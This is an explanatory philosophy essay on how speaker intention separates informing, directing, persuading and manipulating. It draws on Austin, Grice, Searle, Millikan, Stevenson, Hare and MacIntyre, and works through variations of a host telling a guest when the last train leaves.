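# Speaker intention and the line between informing and manipulating

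## What informing, directing, persuading and manipulating mean

Speaker intention is what a speaker aims to bring about in a hearer by communicating. Philosophers of language use it to decide what kind of act an utterance is, for instance whether a remark about the time is a report or a request. Moral philosophers use it to say when influence over another person becomes manipulation.

Informing is communicating so that the hearer comes to believe something because of evidence or the speaker's word. Directing is openly communicating so that the hearer does something, as in a request, an order or a piece of advice. Manipulation is, as a first approximation, influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that usually invites moral criticism, though philosophers dispute any more exact definition.

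A single sentence can illustrate all of these. A guest is having dinner at a friend's house, and the host says, "The last train leaves at ten." The words stay the same in six versions of the story:

- (a) The guest has asked when the last train goes, and the host answers.
- (b) The host is tired and mentions the train as a hint that the guest should leave. The host wants the guest to recognise the hint.
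- (c) The train really does leave at ten. The host mentions it because another visitor is coming later and the host wants the guest to miss that visitor. The guest knows nothing about the visitor, and the host means to keep it that way.
- (d) The last train leaves at midnight, and the host knows it.
- (e) The host says this to every guest at about the same hour, out of habit. The habit empties the house early, which suits the host, who has never noticed that this is what the habit is for.
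- (f) There is no host. The sentence appears on the guest's phone, sent by a travel app whose software tried out many sentences and kept the ones that sold tickets.

For version (d), it matters that the definition of "inform" above is looser than the ordinary English meaning, under which nobody can inform a guest of something false. The definition depends on the belief the speaker is trying to produce, so it covers the liar as well as the honest host.

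### Saying something, and what comes of saying it

A speaker can use the same sentence to do different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. A listener can understand every word and still not know which it is. Philosophers call what a speaker is doing with an utterance its force. Versions (a) and (b) have the same content but differ in force.

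The idea of force comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose book *How To Do Things with Words* is based on lectures he gave at Harvard in 1955. Austin separated three acts that a speaker performs. The locutionary act is uttering a sentence with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as informing, ordering or warning. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as convincing, deterring or misleading someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) gives the example of a speaker who warns that the ice is thin. This is a warning in either case, though it may persuade one person to keep off the ice and encourage another to take the risk.

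Austin offered a rough test for telling acts from effects. In the right circumstances, a speaker can warn or argue by saying "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but nobody can convince someone just by saying "I convince you that". An observer can therefore establish whether someone was arguing without finding out whether anyone was convinced.

By this test, informing and directing count as acts. The host in version (b) has hinted even if the guest pours another glass of wine and stays. Persuading counts as an effect, and manipulating seems to as well, since saying "I hereby manipulate you" accomplishes nothing. Calling something manipulation comments on how a speaker gets, or tries to get, a result. Identifying the speech act as a report, a hint or a piece of advice therefore doesn't settle whether the speaker was manipulating anybody.

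Effects are also a poor guide to what a speaker intended. Austin noted that a speaker may fail to produce an intended effect or may produce an unintended one. For example, a person can deter someone from a plan by innocently mentioning its consequences. In a footnote, Austin added that giving straightforward information almost always affects what people do. If the guest in version (a) hears the answer and fetches a coat, the host has affected the guest's conduct but has still only answered a question.

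Only version (b) contains an indirect request. In a crowded subway car, "You're standing on my foot" normally counts as a demand to move, although the words only describe where someone is standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a remark like this is an indirect request if the speaker intends the hearer to take it as one and the hearer can feasibly work that out. A diner who remarks on the fine weather while hoping for the salt has not requested it, however strong the hope. The host in (b) meets both conditions because he or she means the guest to recognise the intention behind the hint. The host in (c) wants the guest to go just as much, but hides this and so makes no request.

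### What an intention is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the idea: intending to do something in the future, the intention with which a person acts, and doing something intentionally. All three can be present in version (c). The host has intended since the afternoon to keep guest and visitor apart, mentions the train with the intention that the guest leave, and speaks intentionally rather than muttering half asleep.

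These uses do not always apply together. The same entry describes a worker who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after realising that the water is poisoned. We would naturally say that the worker poisons the household intentionally, but the worker neither wants nor intends the harm, which is a foreseen result of doing the job. Likewise, a host may foresee that a remark about trains will make a guest feel unwelcome, but not make the remark for that purpose.

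One tradition reduces an intention to a suitable combination of desire and belief, such as the host's desire for the guest to leave and belief that mentioning the train will make that happen. Michael Bratman rejected this reduction in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). He argued that people are planning creatures who settle in advance on what they will do so that their activities fit together over time and fit with those of other people. Unlike desires, intentions must be compatible with each other to be rational. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but intending to do both would be irrational, because the two cannot belong to one plan that the person could carry out.

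In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, a 1992 article, Michael Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That intention raises the question of how to get to the airport. His plan to see an old friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, so he weighs a cab against a bus. He does not normally reconsider whether to fly on Sunday, because deliberation takes time and other plans, including his wife's, depend on this one. Bratman makes this resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention, although rationality obliges him to think again if he comes to believe that he cannot fly on Sunday. He objects to Donald Davidson's comparison of an intention to an interim report, a verdict open to revision as soon as the facts look different, because it obscures how much a planner gains from leaving some decisions alone.

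Facundo Alonso writes in *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (2024) that forming an intention, unlike having a desire, settles the question of what to do. A settled intention is a commitment to an aim that stays fairly stable over time and shapes the agent's further planning. Two hosts might both say the sentence in version (c). One would be mildly pleased if the guest missed the visitor, but so far has only a wish. The other has a settled intention to make that happen, has served dinner early, and will offer a lift to the station if the remark about the train fails. What each host is prepared to do next would distinguish them, even though their words at the table do not.

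Alonso also concludes that intention as such is less stable than philosophers usually suppose, and that much of its staying power comes from the reasons a person has endorsed for it. He holds that people can form intentions through unconscious processes and for no reason at all, like someone in a coffee shop who starts to doodle. The doodler controls the drawing and will return to it after a brief interruption, but almost any reason to do something else, such as a friend passing in the street, is enough to end it. If Alonso is right, the lack of conscious deliberation behind the habit in version (e) does not by itself show that the host has no intention, but it does not show that the host intends to empty the house either. The host plainly means to utter the sentence, but it is much less clear whether the unnoticed purpose also belongs to the host.

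### Between persuasion and coercion

Suppose a patient needs a drug but does not want to take it. The physician might explain what the drug does, which is rational persuasion if it offers the patient reasons to assess. The physician might instead coerce the patient with a threat so serious that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a case between these two in their 1986 book on informed consent, which contains one of the earliest sustained discussions of manipulation. The physician makes it clear that a refusal will be upsetting, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes the drug to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King counted such in-between cases as manipulation.

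Many different tactics fall between reasoning with someone and forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of Tonya, who plans to do one thing, and Irving, who wants her to do another. Reasoning with her has failed, and he is unwilling to use force. He could exaggerate the advantages of his option, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (often called gaslighting). He could also convince her that her friends will scorn her (peer pressure), or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship (emotional blackmail).

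These tactics seem to have little in common. Exaggeration works best when Tonya doesn't notice it, but the threat to sulk works only if she does. Gaslighting damages her view of herself, while the warning about her friends might be entirely accurate. Given these differences, philosophers have unsurprisingly offered rival definitions of manipulation, as hidden influence, trickery, pressure, or influence with a certain kind of intention.

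Not everything in the middle ground between rational persuasion and coercion looks like manipulation. A photograph of a diseased lung may move a smoker who learns nothing new from it. A job candidate may wear a good suit to make an impression, although one day's clothes are slight evidence of what a person is usually like. Both work partly by non-rational means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as odd to call such influences manipulative. The description "neither rational persuasion nor coercion" therefore narrows down where manipulation can be found, but it doesn't identify which influences are manipulative.

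People also use the word "manipulation" for influence that hardly affects the target's mind. Robert Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night. When the admitting officer refuses, Smith says he will climb the water tower and make a scene. He does so, then returns with the policemen who talked him down. They recommend admission, and the clinic admits him. Smith manipulates the policemen by changing what they believe about him. The officer heard the plan in advance and believes nothing false, but Smith changes the situation until admitting him is the only workable choice. Noggle calls the first kind of manipulation psychological and the second situational. Speech can serve either, but the six remarks about the train all belong with the psychological kind, because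 any effect they have comes through the guest's state of mind.

### Questions to keep apart

Whether a remark aims at the guest's belief or the guest's action is a separate question from whether it is manipulative. Version (a) of the train remark aims at belief and version (b) at action, and neither looks manipulative, since the guest can see what the host is doing in both. Irving's tactics also differ in aim, but people readily call both manipulation. When he exaggerates, he works through what Tonya believes about her options, and when he threatens to sulk, he presses directly on what she will do. In version (c), the host gives the guest a true belief for the sake of an action, and that aim may seem to be what makes the remark suspect. However, the host has the same kind of aim in version (b) and is open about it.

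Whether something is manipulation is also a separate question from whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question and the evaluation question. Suppose the host in version (d) lies about the train because the later visitor is violent and has threatened the guest. One could say that the host manipulated the guest and was right to do it. How natural that sounds depends on how much disapproval the word "manipulated" carries. Noggle contrasts Marcia Baron, who treats the common disapproval of manipulation as a fact that any good account has to explain, with Allen Wood, who uses "manipulation" as a purely descriptive term and leaves the moral assessment for afterwards.

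Any explanation of why manipulation is wrong presupposes some view of what it is, and a very broad definition makes a very strict verdict implausible. If every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, then a job candidate who wore a good suit to an interview would have wronged the interviewer.

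## How speech aimed at belief differs from speech aimed at action

In version (a) of the train remark, the host answers a question, and in version (b), the host uses the same words to ask the guest to leave. The most influential proposal, from the British philosopher Paul Grice, is that the difference lies in the speaker's intentions. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) asked what has to be true of a person who means something by a word or a gesture, and answered with three intentions, each building on the one before.

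### Grice's three clauses

Grice distinguished two senses of "mean" and wanted to explain the second. In the first, it is a contradiction to say that a patient's spots mean measles but the patient doesn't have measles. In the second, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor who rang it is wrong.

Grice held that to mean something, a speaker must intend the audience both to believe it and to recognise that intention. To show why the second condition is needed, he imagined a man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. The man intends to produce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything.

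Even with that addition, the account covers too many cases. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He wants her to believe that John is dead, and he doesn't mind her seeing that he wants this. Grice thought Herod has openly let her know that John is dead without telling her so. To find what was missing, Grice compared two ways of making Mr. X suspect his wife. Someone could show him a photograph of another man being too familiar with her, or could draw the same scene and show him the drawing. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident. He might take the drawing for a doodle, so it can persuade him only if he sees that somebody is trying to inform him.

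On Grice's analysis, then, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker produces it intending

1. to have a certain effect on an audience,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
3. that the recognition help to bring the effect about.

Grice also restricted the kind of effect a speaker must intend in order to mean something. He imagined a man who blushes whenever he hears a certain grunt and recognises it as a sign that Grice wants him to blush. Grice denied that the grunt would mean anything, because the audience's recognition of the intention has to be "a reason and not merely a cause". The man cannot choose whether to blush, whereas people can refuse to believe what someone tells them or to do what someone asks.

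### Beliefs and actions as intended effects

The first clause of Grice's analysis mentions only "a certain effect", and he distinguished statements from imperatives by what that effect is. A speaker intends a statement to make the audience believe something and an imperative to make them do something. In both cases, we specify what the speaker meant by specifying the intended effect.

Grice's examples of imperatives repeat the contrast between the photograph and the drawing. He imagines wanting a very greedy man to leave his room. If Grice throws a pound note out of the window, the man will run after it whether or not he understands why Grice threw it, so Grice has not meant anything by throwing it. If Grice points to the door instead, he is relying on the man to recognize what he wants. Similarly, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but he tells the driver to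 stop only if he waves.

Speakers often want an utterance to have several effects in succession. Grice held that only the primary intention, the one whose recognition by the hearer is supposed to help produce the intended effect, determines what the speaker means. If a speaker tells a man something to get him to act, and intends the information alone to move him, the action is not part of what the speaker means. A doctor who tells a patient that a mole looks suspicious, hoping the patient will book an operation, means only that the mole looks suspicious.

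Grice changed both effects in a 1969 paper. He now held that a speaker who uses an imperative intends the hearer to form an intention to act, and that the act itself is a further aim. A speaker who makes a statement intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes it, often in the hope that the hearer will come to believe it too. Both effects are now attitudes of the hearer. The change helps with an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* illustrates with an exam. A student who answers that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 is not trying to make the teacher believe it, since the teacher already does, but may well be trying to show the teacher what the student believes.

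One objection to the revision is that the guest in version (a) wants to know about the train, not about the host's state of mind. John McDowell raised this objection against Peter Strawson, who had adopted a similar account of statements. McDowell argued that the main point of an assertion is to let people know about its subject matter. The revision also does not answer other counterexamples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a station employee who reads out over the loudspeaker that the next London train departs at four. The employee may not care what any passenger comes to think, yet the announcement clearly means something.

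Ian Rumfitt, in *Meaning and Speech Acts* (2024), presses the objection with a harsher case. The Birmingham Six were Irishmen wrongly convicted of murder after the bombing of two pubs in 1974. The police were certain that two of them had handled explosives, because of a chemical test that had actually reacted to laminated playing cards. Rumfitt considers a suspect who told his interrogators that he had played no part in planting the bombs, knowing they had no chance of being persuaded that he was sincere. Grice himself held that people cannot intend a result they see no chance of achieving. If so, the suspect did not intend to convince the police of anything, but he certainly told them he was innocent.

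Rumfitt thinks the case works even without Grice's principle about intention, because the suspect told the police something although he failed to convince them. That argument seems too quick, since the analysis requires a speaker to intend an effect, and people can intend effects they fail to produce. If we accept the principle, however, the example is hard to answer.

He himself proposes that to tell someone something is to offer them an assurance that it is true, and so to become answerable to them for it. The hearer can turn the offer down, as the police did. A hearer who accepts it gains a right to complain if the claim proves false. An eavesdropper can call the speaker unreliable but cannot protest, "You told me." Most telling aims at belief, but the suspect told the police that he was innocent without trying to make them believe it, and he did not inform them of it.

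### Direction of fit

Statements and orders also differ in what has gone wrong when the words and the facts disagree. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a man who goes shopping with a list. John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), retells the story with a detective who follows the man around the supermarket and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. Suppose both include bacon, but the man actually bought pork chops. The detective can correct his error by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops" on his list. Changing the shopper's list wouldn't correct his mistake, because he bought the wrong thing.

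Searle called this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's words, like a report, are supposed to match the world. The shopper, like someone who has received an order, is supposed to make the world match the words. Direction of fit alone does not distinguish orders and requests from promises, which have the same direction. Searle tried to merge the two classes but gave up. A promise commits the speaker to doing something, whereas a request is an attempt to get the hearer to do something.

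He built his classes of speech acts from direction of fit together with two further features: the point of the act, and the psychological state that the speaker expresses in performing it. Two of his five classes matter here. Assertives (his 1975 paper calls them "representatives") commit the speaker to something's being the case. Their words are supposed to fit the world, and the speaker expresses a belief. Directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something. The world is supposed to come to fit the words, and the speaker expresses a want. Searle abbreviated the two as

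- ⊢ ↓ B(p) for assertives, and
- ! ↑ W(H does A) for directives.

The first symbol marks the point of the act, and the arrow marks its direction of fit. B(p) stands for believing that p, and W(H does A) stands for wanting the hearer, H, to do an action, A. Assertives range in strength from putting forward a hypothesis to swearing an oath, and directives range from a mild invitation to a fierce command. Questions count as directives because they are attempts to get the hearer to say something.

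Unlike Grice, Searle denied that statements are by definition attempts to produce effects in hearers. In his account, an assertive commits the speaker to the truth of what is said, whether or not the speaker cares what anyone believes, so the station employee and the suspect in Birmingham are not counterexamples. Directives differ because Searle defines them as attempts to get the hearer to act.

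### Directives the speaker does not mean

A speaker can express a belief or a want without having it. Searle called the expressed state the act's sincerity condition. On the standard account of insincerity, which follows from this condition, an assertion is insincere if the speaker does not believe it, and a directive is insincere if the speaker does not want the hearer to comply. On this account, the host's hint in version (b) would be insincere if the host privately hoped the guest would ignore it and dropped it only because a tired partner had signalled for it.

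Some philosophers deny that directives can be insincere. In *Authentic Speech and Insincerity* (2023), Elmar Unnsteinsson lists Jane Heal and Mark Siebel among them, along with Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer, who hold that the relevant desire is always present. Unnsteinsson grants for the sake of argument that a speaker can lack the desire, but denies that this is what makes a directive insincere.

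He begins with the attitude that each kind of speech is meant to produce. Someone who asserts that it is raining normally aims to make the hearer believe it, and is insincere if he or she doesn't believe it. Someone who tells a friend to go home aims to make the friend intend to go home. (Daniel Harris has argued that this explains why nobody can properly command another person to stop having nightmares, since people can't simply form the intention to stop.) Whether the speaker also intends to go home doesn't affect sincerity, so the standard account has to test for a different attitude, wanting something of the friend. Nobody applies that test to assertions, since a speaker who believes that it is raining is not insincere in saying so merely because he or she doesn't want the hearer to believe it.

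The two tests can give different results when people talk to themselves. Unnsteinsson imagines a skydiver at the edge of the aircraft who says "Jump!" to herself. She wants the word to make her intend to jump, but she has never had that intention. The standard account ought to count her command as sincere, because she wants it to have that effect. Unnsteinsson thinks it is insincere. He compares it with a man telling the mirror that he isn't bald, who is lying to himself even though he wishes he could believe it.

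Unnsteinsson therefore uses two tests. An utterance is sincere if the speaker has the attitude they communicate, and genuine if the speaker intends to produce that attitude in the hearer. By these tests, the host with the tired partner has made a fake request rather than an insincere one.

This counts against the standard account only to the extent that assertions and directives should have the same structure. Unnsteinsson supports that assumption with evidence that children acquire declarative and imperative sentences at similar stages. This makes a shared mechanism plausible, but it hardly settles how insincerity works. The skydiver example is also open to question, because someone who wants a command to make her jump may seem to want to jump already. The dispute matters less for the guest, who could reasonably feel misled under either description because the host expressed a wish without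 having it.

### Requests in disguise, warnings and advice

A hearer has to work out that a remark such as "You're standing on my foot" is a request, and Grice later explained how hearers make this kind of inference. They assume that the speaker is cooperating in the conversation, notice that the literal content would contribute little, and look for something else the speaker could expect them to work out. When Alice asks Bill whether he wants to go to the cinema and he replies that he has to work, she infers in the same way that he isn't coming.

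Warnings and advice are harder to classify, because the same verb can introduce either kind of act. Searle observes that "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" is an assertive, while "I warn you to stay away from my wife" is a directive. Similarly, a railway can advise passengers that a train will be late, and a lawyer can advise a client to leave. Searle adds that warning and advising can be both at once. A walker who shouts "That bull is about to charge!" to a stranger in the field may be reporting a fact and urging the stranger to run. The shout can then fail either because the walker is mistaken and the bull is asleep, or because the stranger stands still.

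These examples are consistent with the distinction between the two aims, because it classifies what a speaker is doing, and a speaker can do more than one thing with the same sentence. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan raised a more serious difficulty by arguing that some signals both describe and direct without combining two separate messages.

### Millikan's two-way signals

Millikan (1995) named *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her simplest example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call brings the chicks to the food, and it helps them only if there is food where she is calling. It therefore both directs the chicks to come and eat and describes the place as having food.

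Millikan supposes that the food call leads a chick straight to movement, without the chick first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting its desire to eat, and working out what to do. This is why she regards such signals as more primitive than either statements or commands. An animal needs some capacity for practical inference to combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure command with information, but a chick can respond to the call without it. She thinks the dances honey bees use to guide each other to nectar probably work the same way.

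Millikan cannot explain what such signals are for by appealing to intentions like those in Grice's analysis, so she defines the proper function of any type of thing as whatever it has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. This need not be what the thing usually does. The blink reflex, for example, is often triggered needlessly, but it has survived because it sometimes keeps dirt out of the eye.

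Speakers keep using certain words and sentence patterns because these often enough have the effects they want. Hearers keep responding in the standard way because they often enough benefit from it. If most declarative sentences were false, hearers would have no reason to keep believing them, and children could hardly learn what the sentences mean. Millikan concludes that the ordinary declarative pattern has the function of producing true beliefs. The imperative pattern has survived because hearers often enough comply with it.

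Millikan's account fits the station announcement better than Grice's does. The employee may not care what passengers believe, but the sentence has its form because such sentences have informed people in the past. Grice had noticed a similar difficulty with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it very unnatural to say that somebody meant this by it. Millikan's account does not require that anyone did.

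She still gives speakers' intentions a role. An intention can give a particular utterance a further function besides its public one, as when someone drops a hint. The two functions may also conflict, as when a liar tries to produce a false belief with a form whose function is to produce true ones.

Millikan also finds two-way signals in the public layer of human language. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" describes how people behave and at the same time tells the child how to behave. According to Millikan, the child does not have to work out the second message from the first. People keep using such sentences because they do both jobs. She treats strict orders likewise. "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" gives the soldier both an intention and an expectation, and it is supposed to do so without the soldier making any decision. This is hard to reconcile with Grice's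 requirement that recognizing the speaker's intention should give the hearer a reason, since a soldier who simply finds himself intending to report at six has not obviously weighed any reasons.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Marc Artiga objects that once theories such as Millikan's, which explain content by biological function, allow that simple representations both describe and direct, they imply that all representations do. Millikan's own example of a purely descriptive state is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. If Artiga is right, her theory would have to treat that belief as directing action too, and would lose the contrast between describing and directing that it was supposed to explain. Grice's way of drawing the contrast would be unaffected, because it depends on what a speaker intends and not on a general theory of representation.

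### The answer and the hint

All of these accounts can explain how the first two train remarks differ. In version (a), the host intends the guest to believe that the last train leaves at ten, intends the guest to recognize that intention, and expects the guest to rely on the host's word. If the train leaves at a quarter past ten, the host has made a mistake. The host may also hope that the guest will catch the train, but that hope is not part of what the host means.

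In version (b), the host makes the same statement and is just as answerable for its truth, but also wants the guest to leave and intends the guest's recognition of that wish to help bring it about. Since nobody had mentioned trains, the guest has to work out why the host brought up the timetable. A guest who understands and stays another hour anyway has declined a request, but this doesn't make the host's statement false. For Millikan, the sentence keeps its ordinary descriptive function in both versions, and the host's intention adds a directive function in (b). A host who turned off the heating to make the guest leave would, like Grice throwing money out of the window, be trying to produce an action without requesting it.

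Like the host in (b), a surgeon who says "Clamp" to a nurse is trying to change what the listener does. Nobody would ordinarily call this manipulation, because the nurse knows what the surgeon wants and can respond to it as an order. An open directive can still be wrong, since an armed robber who openly orders people to raise their hands is coercing them. But because the surgeon's order aims at action without manipulating anyone, and Irving's exaggerations manipulate Tonya through her beliefs, whether speech aims at belief or action cannot by itself determine whether it is manipulative.

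## Whether moral advice guides people or merely influences them

Like a surgeon's order, most advice is an open attempt to affect what someone does, but it also leaves the decision to the hearer. It therefore seems about as far from manipulation as such an attempt can be. In the 1930s, however, several philosophers argued that moral advice works mainly on people's feelings. Their critics replied that, if so, nobody could distinguish advising people from manipulating them.

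Suppose Paul discovers that his sister's business partner is taking money from the shop the two women run. He asks his friend Helen what to do, and she says, "You ought to tell your sister." If moral judgments state facts, Helen has told Paul something he can check or dispute. A. J. Ayer denied in 1936 that moral judgments state facts. *How to Guide with Words* (Jiwon Kim, 2025) recounts his view that moral words express the speaker's feelings and serve to arouse similar feelings in the hearer, and so to prompt action. For Ayer, telling people that honesty is their duty is close to commanding them to be honest, while telling them that honesty is good is closer to a suggestion. His view raises the question of whether Helen is guiding Paul or merely influencing him.

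### Stevenson on changing attitudes

Ayer's view is a form of emotivism, the theory that moral language mainly expresses and shapes attitudes. Charles Leslie Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) defends it more carefully, starting with three conditions that any account of "good" should meet. People must be able to disagree sensibly about what is good, science alone must not be able to settle the matter, and recognising that something is good must make a person more inclined to favour it. Defining "good" as "what most people approve of" fails the last condition, because Paul could learn from a poll that most people approve of telling his sister and feel no more inclined to do it.

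Stevenson concluded that people use moral judgments mainly to influence attitudes, including those of their hearers. He gives the example of a munitions maker who declares that war is good. If the man meant only that he approved of war, he would not need to argue so heatedly, since everyone would believe him at once. If he meant that most people approved of it, he would have to back down on learning that they didn't. In fact, he might insist more strongly, because there would be more minds to change.

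Stevenson called a use of words "descriptive" if the speaker's purpose is to communicate beliefs, and "dynamic" if it is to express feelings or move people to attitudes or actions. By this test, the host's remark about the last train is descriptive if it answers a guest's question, and both descriptive and dynamic if it hints that the guest should leave.

He distinguished a word's meaning from these purposes, which change from one occasion to the next. He used "emotive meaning" for a word's lasting tendency, acquired through its history, to express or arouse feeling. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same woman, but a man who innocently uses the first will probably offend her. Words such as "good" and "ought" have an emotive meaning that makes them suited to changing people's attitudes.

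On this account, Helen's advice means roughly "I approve of your telling her; do so as well." Stevenson used this model in his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*, but thought it misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he found the imperative too blunt and worried that it made moral discussion look like an effort to convert people. In the 1937 paper, he had said that moral sentences work more subtly than imperatives and in a "less fully conscious way". Nobody can start liking something just by trying, so an order to like it is useless. A moral judgment draws the hearer's attention to the thing being judged, and the speaker's evident approval encourages the hearer to approve of it too.

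Helen can also give reasons. She might point out that Paul's sister is about to sign a five-year lease with the partner, which could well change Paul's mind if he cares about her future. Stevenson thought that reasons of this kind usually do much more to resolve a disagreement than the emotive force of the moral words. But two people might agree about every consequence of paying a public dole and still disagree about whether to pay it, because one is sympathetic and the other is cold. The sympathetic one can then only try to move the other, perhaps by describing the sufferings of the poor. Stevenson called this persuasion, the nonrational use of language to change attitudes. He saw nothing contemptible in it, and believed that people's characters develop through this kind of contact with others.

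### Persuasive definitions

A persuasive definition, in Stevenson's sense, gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotive meaning, so that people's approval or disapproval shifts to something else. In his example, one man denies that a friend is cultured, because the friend has had little schooling and speaks ungrammatically. Another replies that "culture" in its true sense means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has in abundance. Since "culture" is a word of praise, the second speaker redefines it to make the first admire their friend, not to report how people use the word.

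Helen might do the same with "loyalty". Paul says that a loyal brother stays out of his sister's affairs, and Helen answers that true loyalty means telling people what they don't want to hear. Paul has learned nothing about his sister or her partner, but if he accepts the definition, he can no longer think of his silence as loyal. He may notice what Helen is doing and object that this isn't what he means by loyalty. If he doesn't notice, his attitude may change without his asking whether it should. Helen may not realize what she is doing either, since Stevenson allowed that the purpose behind a persuasive definition can be unconscious.

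### Hare on telling and getting

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare agreed with the emotivists that moral judgments do more than state facts, but he thought the emotivists had misdescribed what people do with those judgments. He argued this in "Freedom of the Will" (1951). Satris, in *Hare's critique of emotivism*, considers it Hare's most serious and sustained attack on Stevenson.

Hare contrasts the verbs "advise", "order", "command" and "tell to" with "persuade", "induce", "cause" and "get". This matches Austin's contrast between acts and effects, since Helen can advise Paul without persuading him. Hare adds that the two groups differ in the means they allow. In an example that Kim quotes, interrogators can use a thumbscrew to persuade a man to talk, but not to order him to talk, so persuading someone need not involve communicating with him.

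In *R. M. Hare (Richard Mervyn Hare) An Annotated Bibliography*, Burgess-Jackson summarises Hare's point as being that advice addresses people as free and rational, whereas persuasion addresses them as beings with feelings. Like Stevenson, Hare used "persuasion" to mean nonrational persuasion. He thought that treating moral judgment as persuasion makes ethics irrational.

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare argued that the main purpose of a moral judgment is to answer the question "What shall I do?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that "You ought to tell her" entails the imperative "Tell her", and that imperatives have logical relations with one another. Suppose Paul learned of the thefts in confidence, and Helen also says that he ought never to break a confidence. He cannot follow both of her instructions. Paul can point this out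 whether or not her words make him feel anything, so her advice is open to rational criticism even though it does not state a fact.

The standard objection is that people often agree they ought to do something and then don't do it. Paul may accept Helen's advice and never make the call. Hare's first answer was that such people are either psychologically unable to act or using "ought" in a weakened sense. Neither explanation seems to fit every case, and Hare later accepted that different things go wrong in different cases.

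Hare's criticism of Stevenson is only partly fair. Hare accused emotivists of confusing the meaning of moral words with the effects of using them, but Stevenson had explicitly separated a word's meaning from a speaker's purpose in using it on a particular occasion. Stevenson still treated emotive meaning as a tendency to express or arouse feelings, though, so Hare could object that someone may understand moral advice without feeling moved by it.

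The two theories differ more clearly over why an adviser should take advice back. Suppose Paul's sister is at sea and he has no way to reach her. Stevenson and Hare would both expect Helen to withdraw her advice that Paul tell his sister now. On Stevenson's account, in a 1938 paper that Kim examines, Helen's judgment has lost its purpose because it can no longer affect what Paul does. On Hare's account, "ought" offers guidance, and nobody can instruct a person to do the impossible.

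Now suppose that the sister is at home by the phone, but Helen is certain that Paul will never call. Her advice is just as unlikely to have any effect, yet she has no reason to take it back. Kim mentions real cases like this, including Martin Luther King Jr.'s reply to the white moderates who had told him to wait. He was unlikely to persuade them. Stevenson could say that such speakers hope to influence other people, or the same people later. That is often true, but Helen may be alone with Paul and expect her advice never to have any effect. Hare's explanation fits this case better.

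However, the difference between telling someone to do something and getting them to do it does not separate guidance from manipulation. Orders count as telling, including an armed robber's. A person can also give advice to get somebody to do something, and then both of Hare's groups of verbs apply to the same remark.

W. D. Falk's "Goading and Guiding" (1953) emphasizes reasons instead. To goad people is to use speech to prod them into acting, while to guide them is to help them see what they have reason to do. Helen guides Paul if she shows him why his sister needs to know. She goads him if she raises the subject every evening until he calls his sister to get some peace. The distinction also raises a problem for Hare, because the imperative "Tell her!" gives Paul no reason to obey it and so looks more like goading than guiding.

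### MacIntyre's charge

Alasdair MacIntyre extended the criticism from moral language to society in *After Virtue* (1981). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes the book as diagnosing a "culture of emotivism". In Chapter 3, MacIntyre argues that emotivism removes any genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations.

MacIntyre starts from Kant's contrast between treating people as ends and treating them as means. To treat Paul as an end, Helen must offer him what she takes to be good reasons and let him assess them. If she uses whatever considerations will work on him, she treats him as a means. MacIntyre thinks this contrast requires standards for good reasons that don't depend on what either of them happens to want. If emotivism is true, morality has no such standards, and Helen's remark about the lease and her redefinition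 of loyalty are only two ways of influencing Paul. MacIntyre's example of someone who lives by this outlook is the bureaucratic manager, who takes the organisation's ends as given and cares only about pursuing them efficiently.

Taken literally, the charge is too strong, because an emotivist can still distinguish open from hidden influence. An emotivist needs no theory of moral truth to recognise whether Helen wants Paul to notice what she is doing, since that is a fact about her. She might tell him frankly that she hopes to change his mind and ask what he thinks. Stevenson pictured moral argument in much this way, with each person trying to move the other but perhaps also willing to listen. Or she might slip in her definition of loyalty and hope that he misses it. Stevenson does blur the line by saying that moral words work in a less than fully conscious way, since even Helen's frankest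 advice would then affect Paul in ways he didn't notice. But a slight influence she isn't trying to conceal still differs from one she is counting on him to miss.

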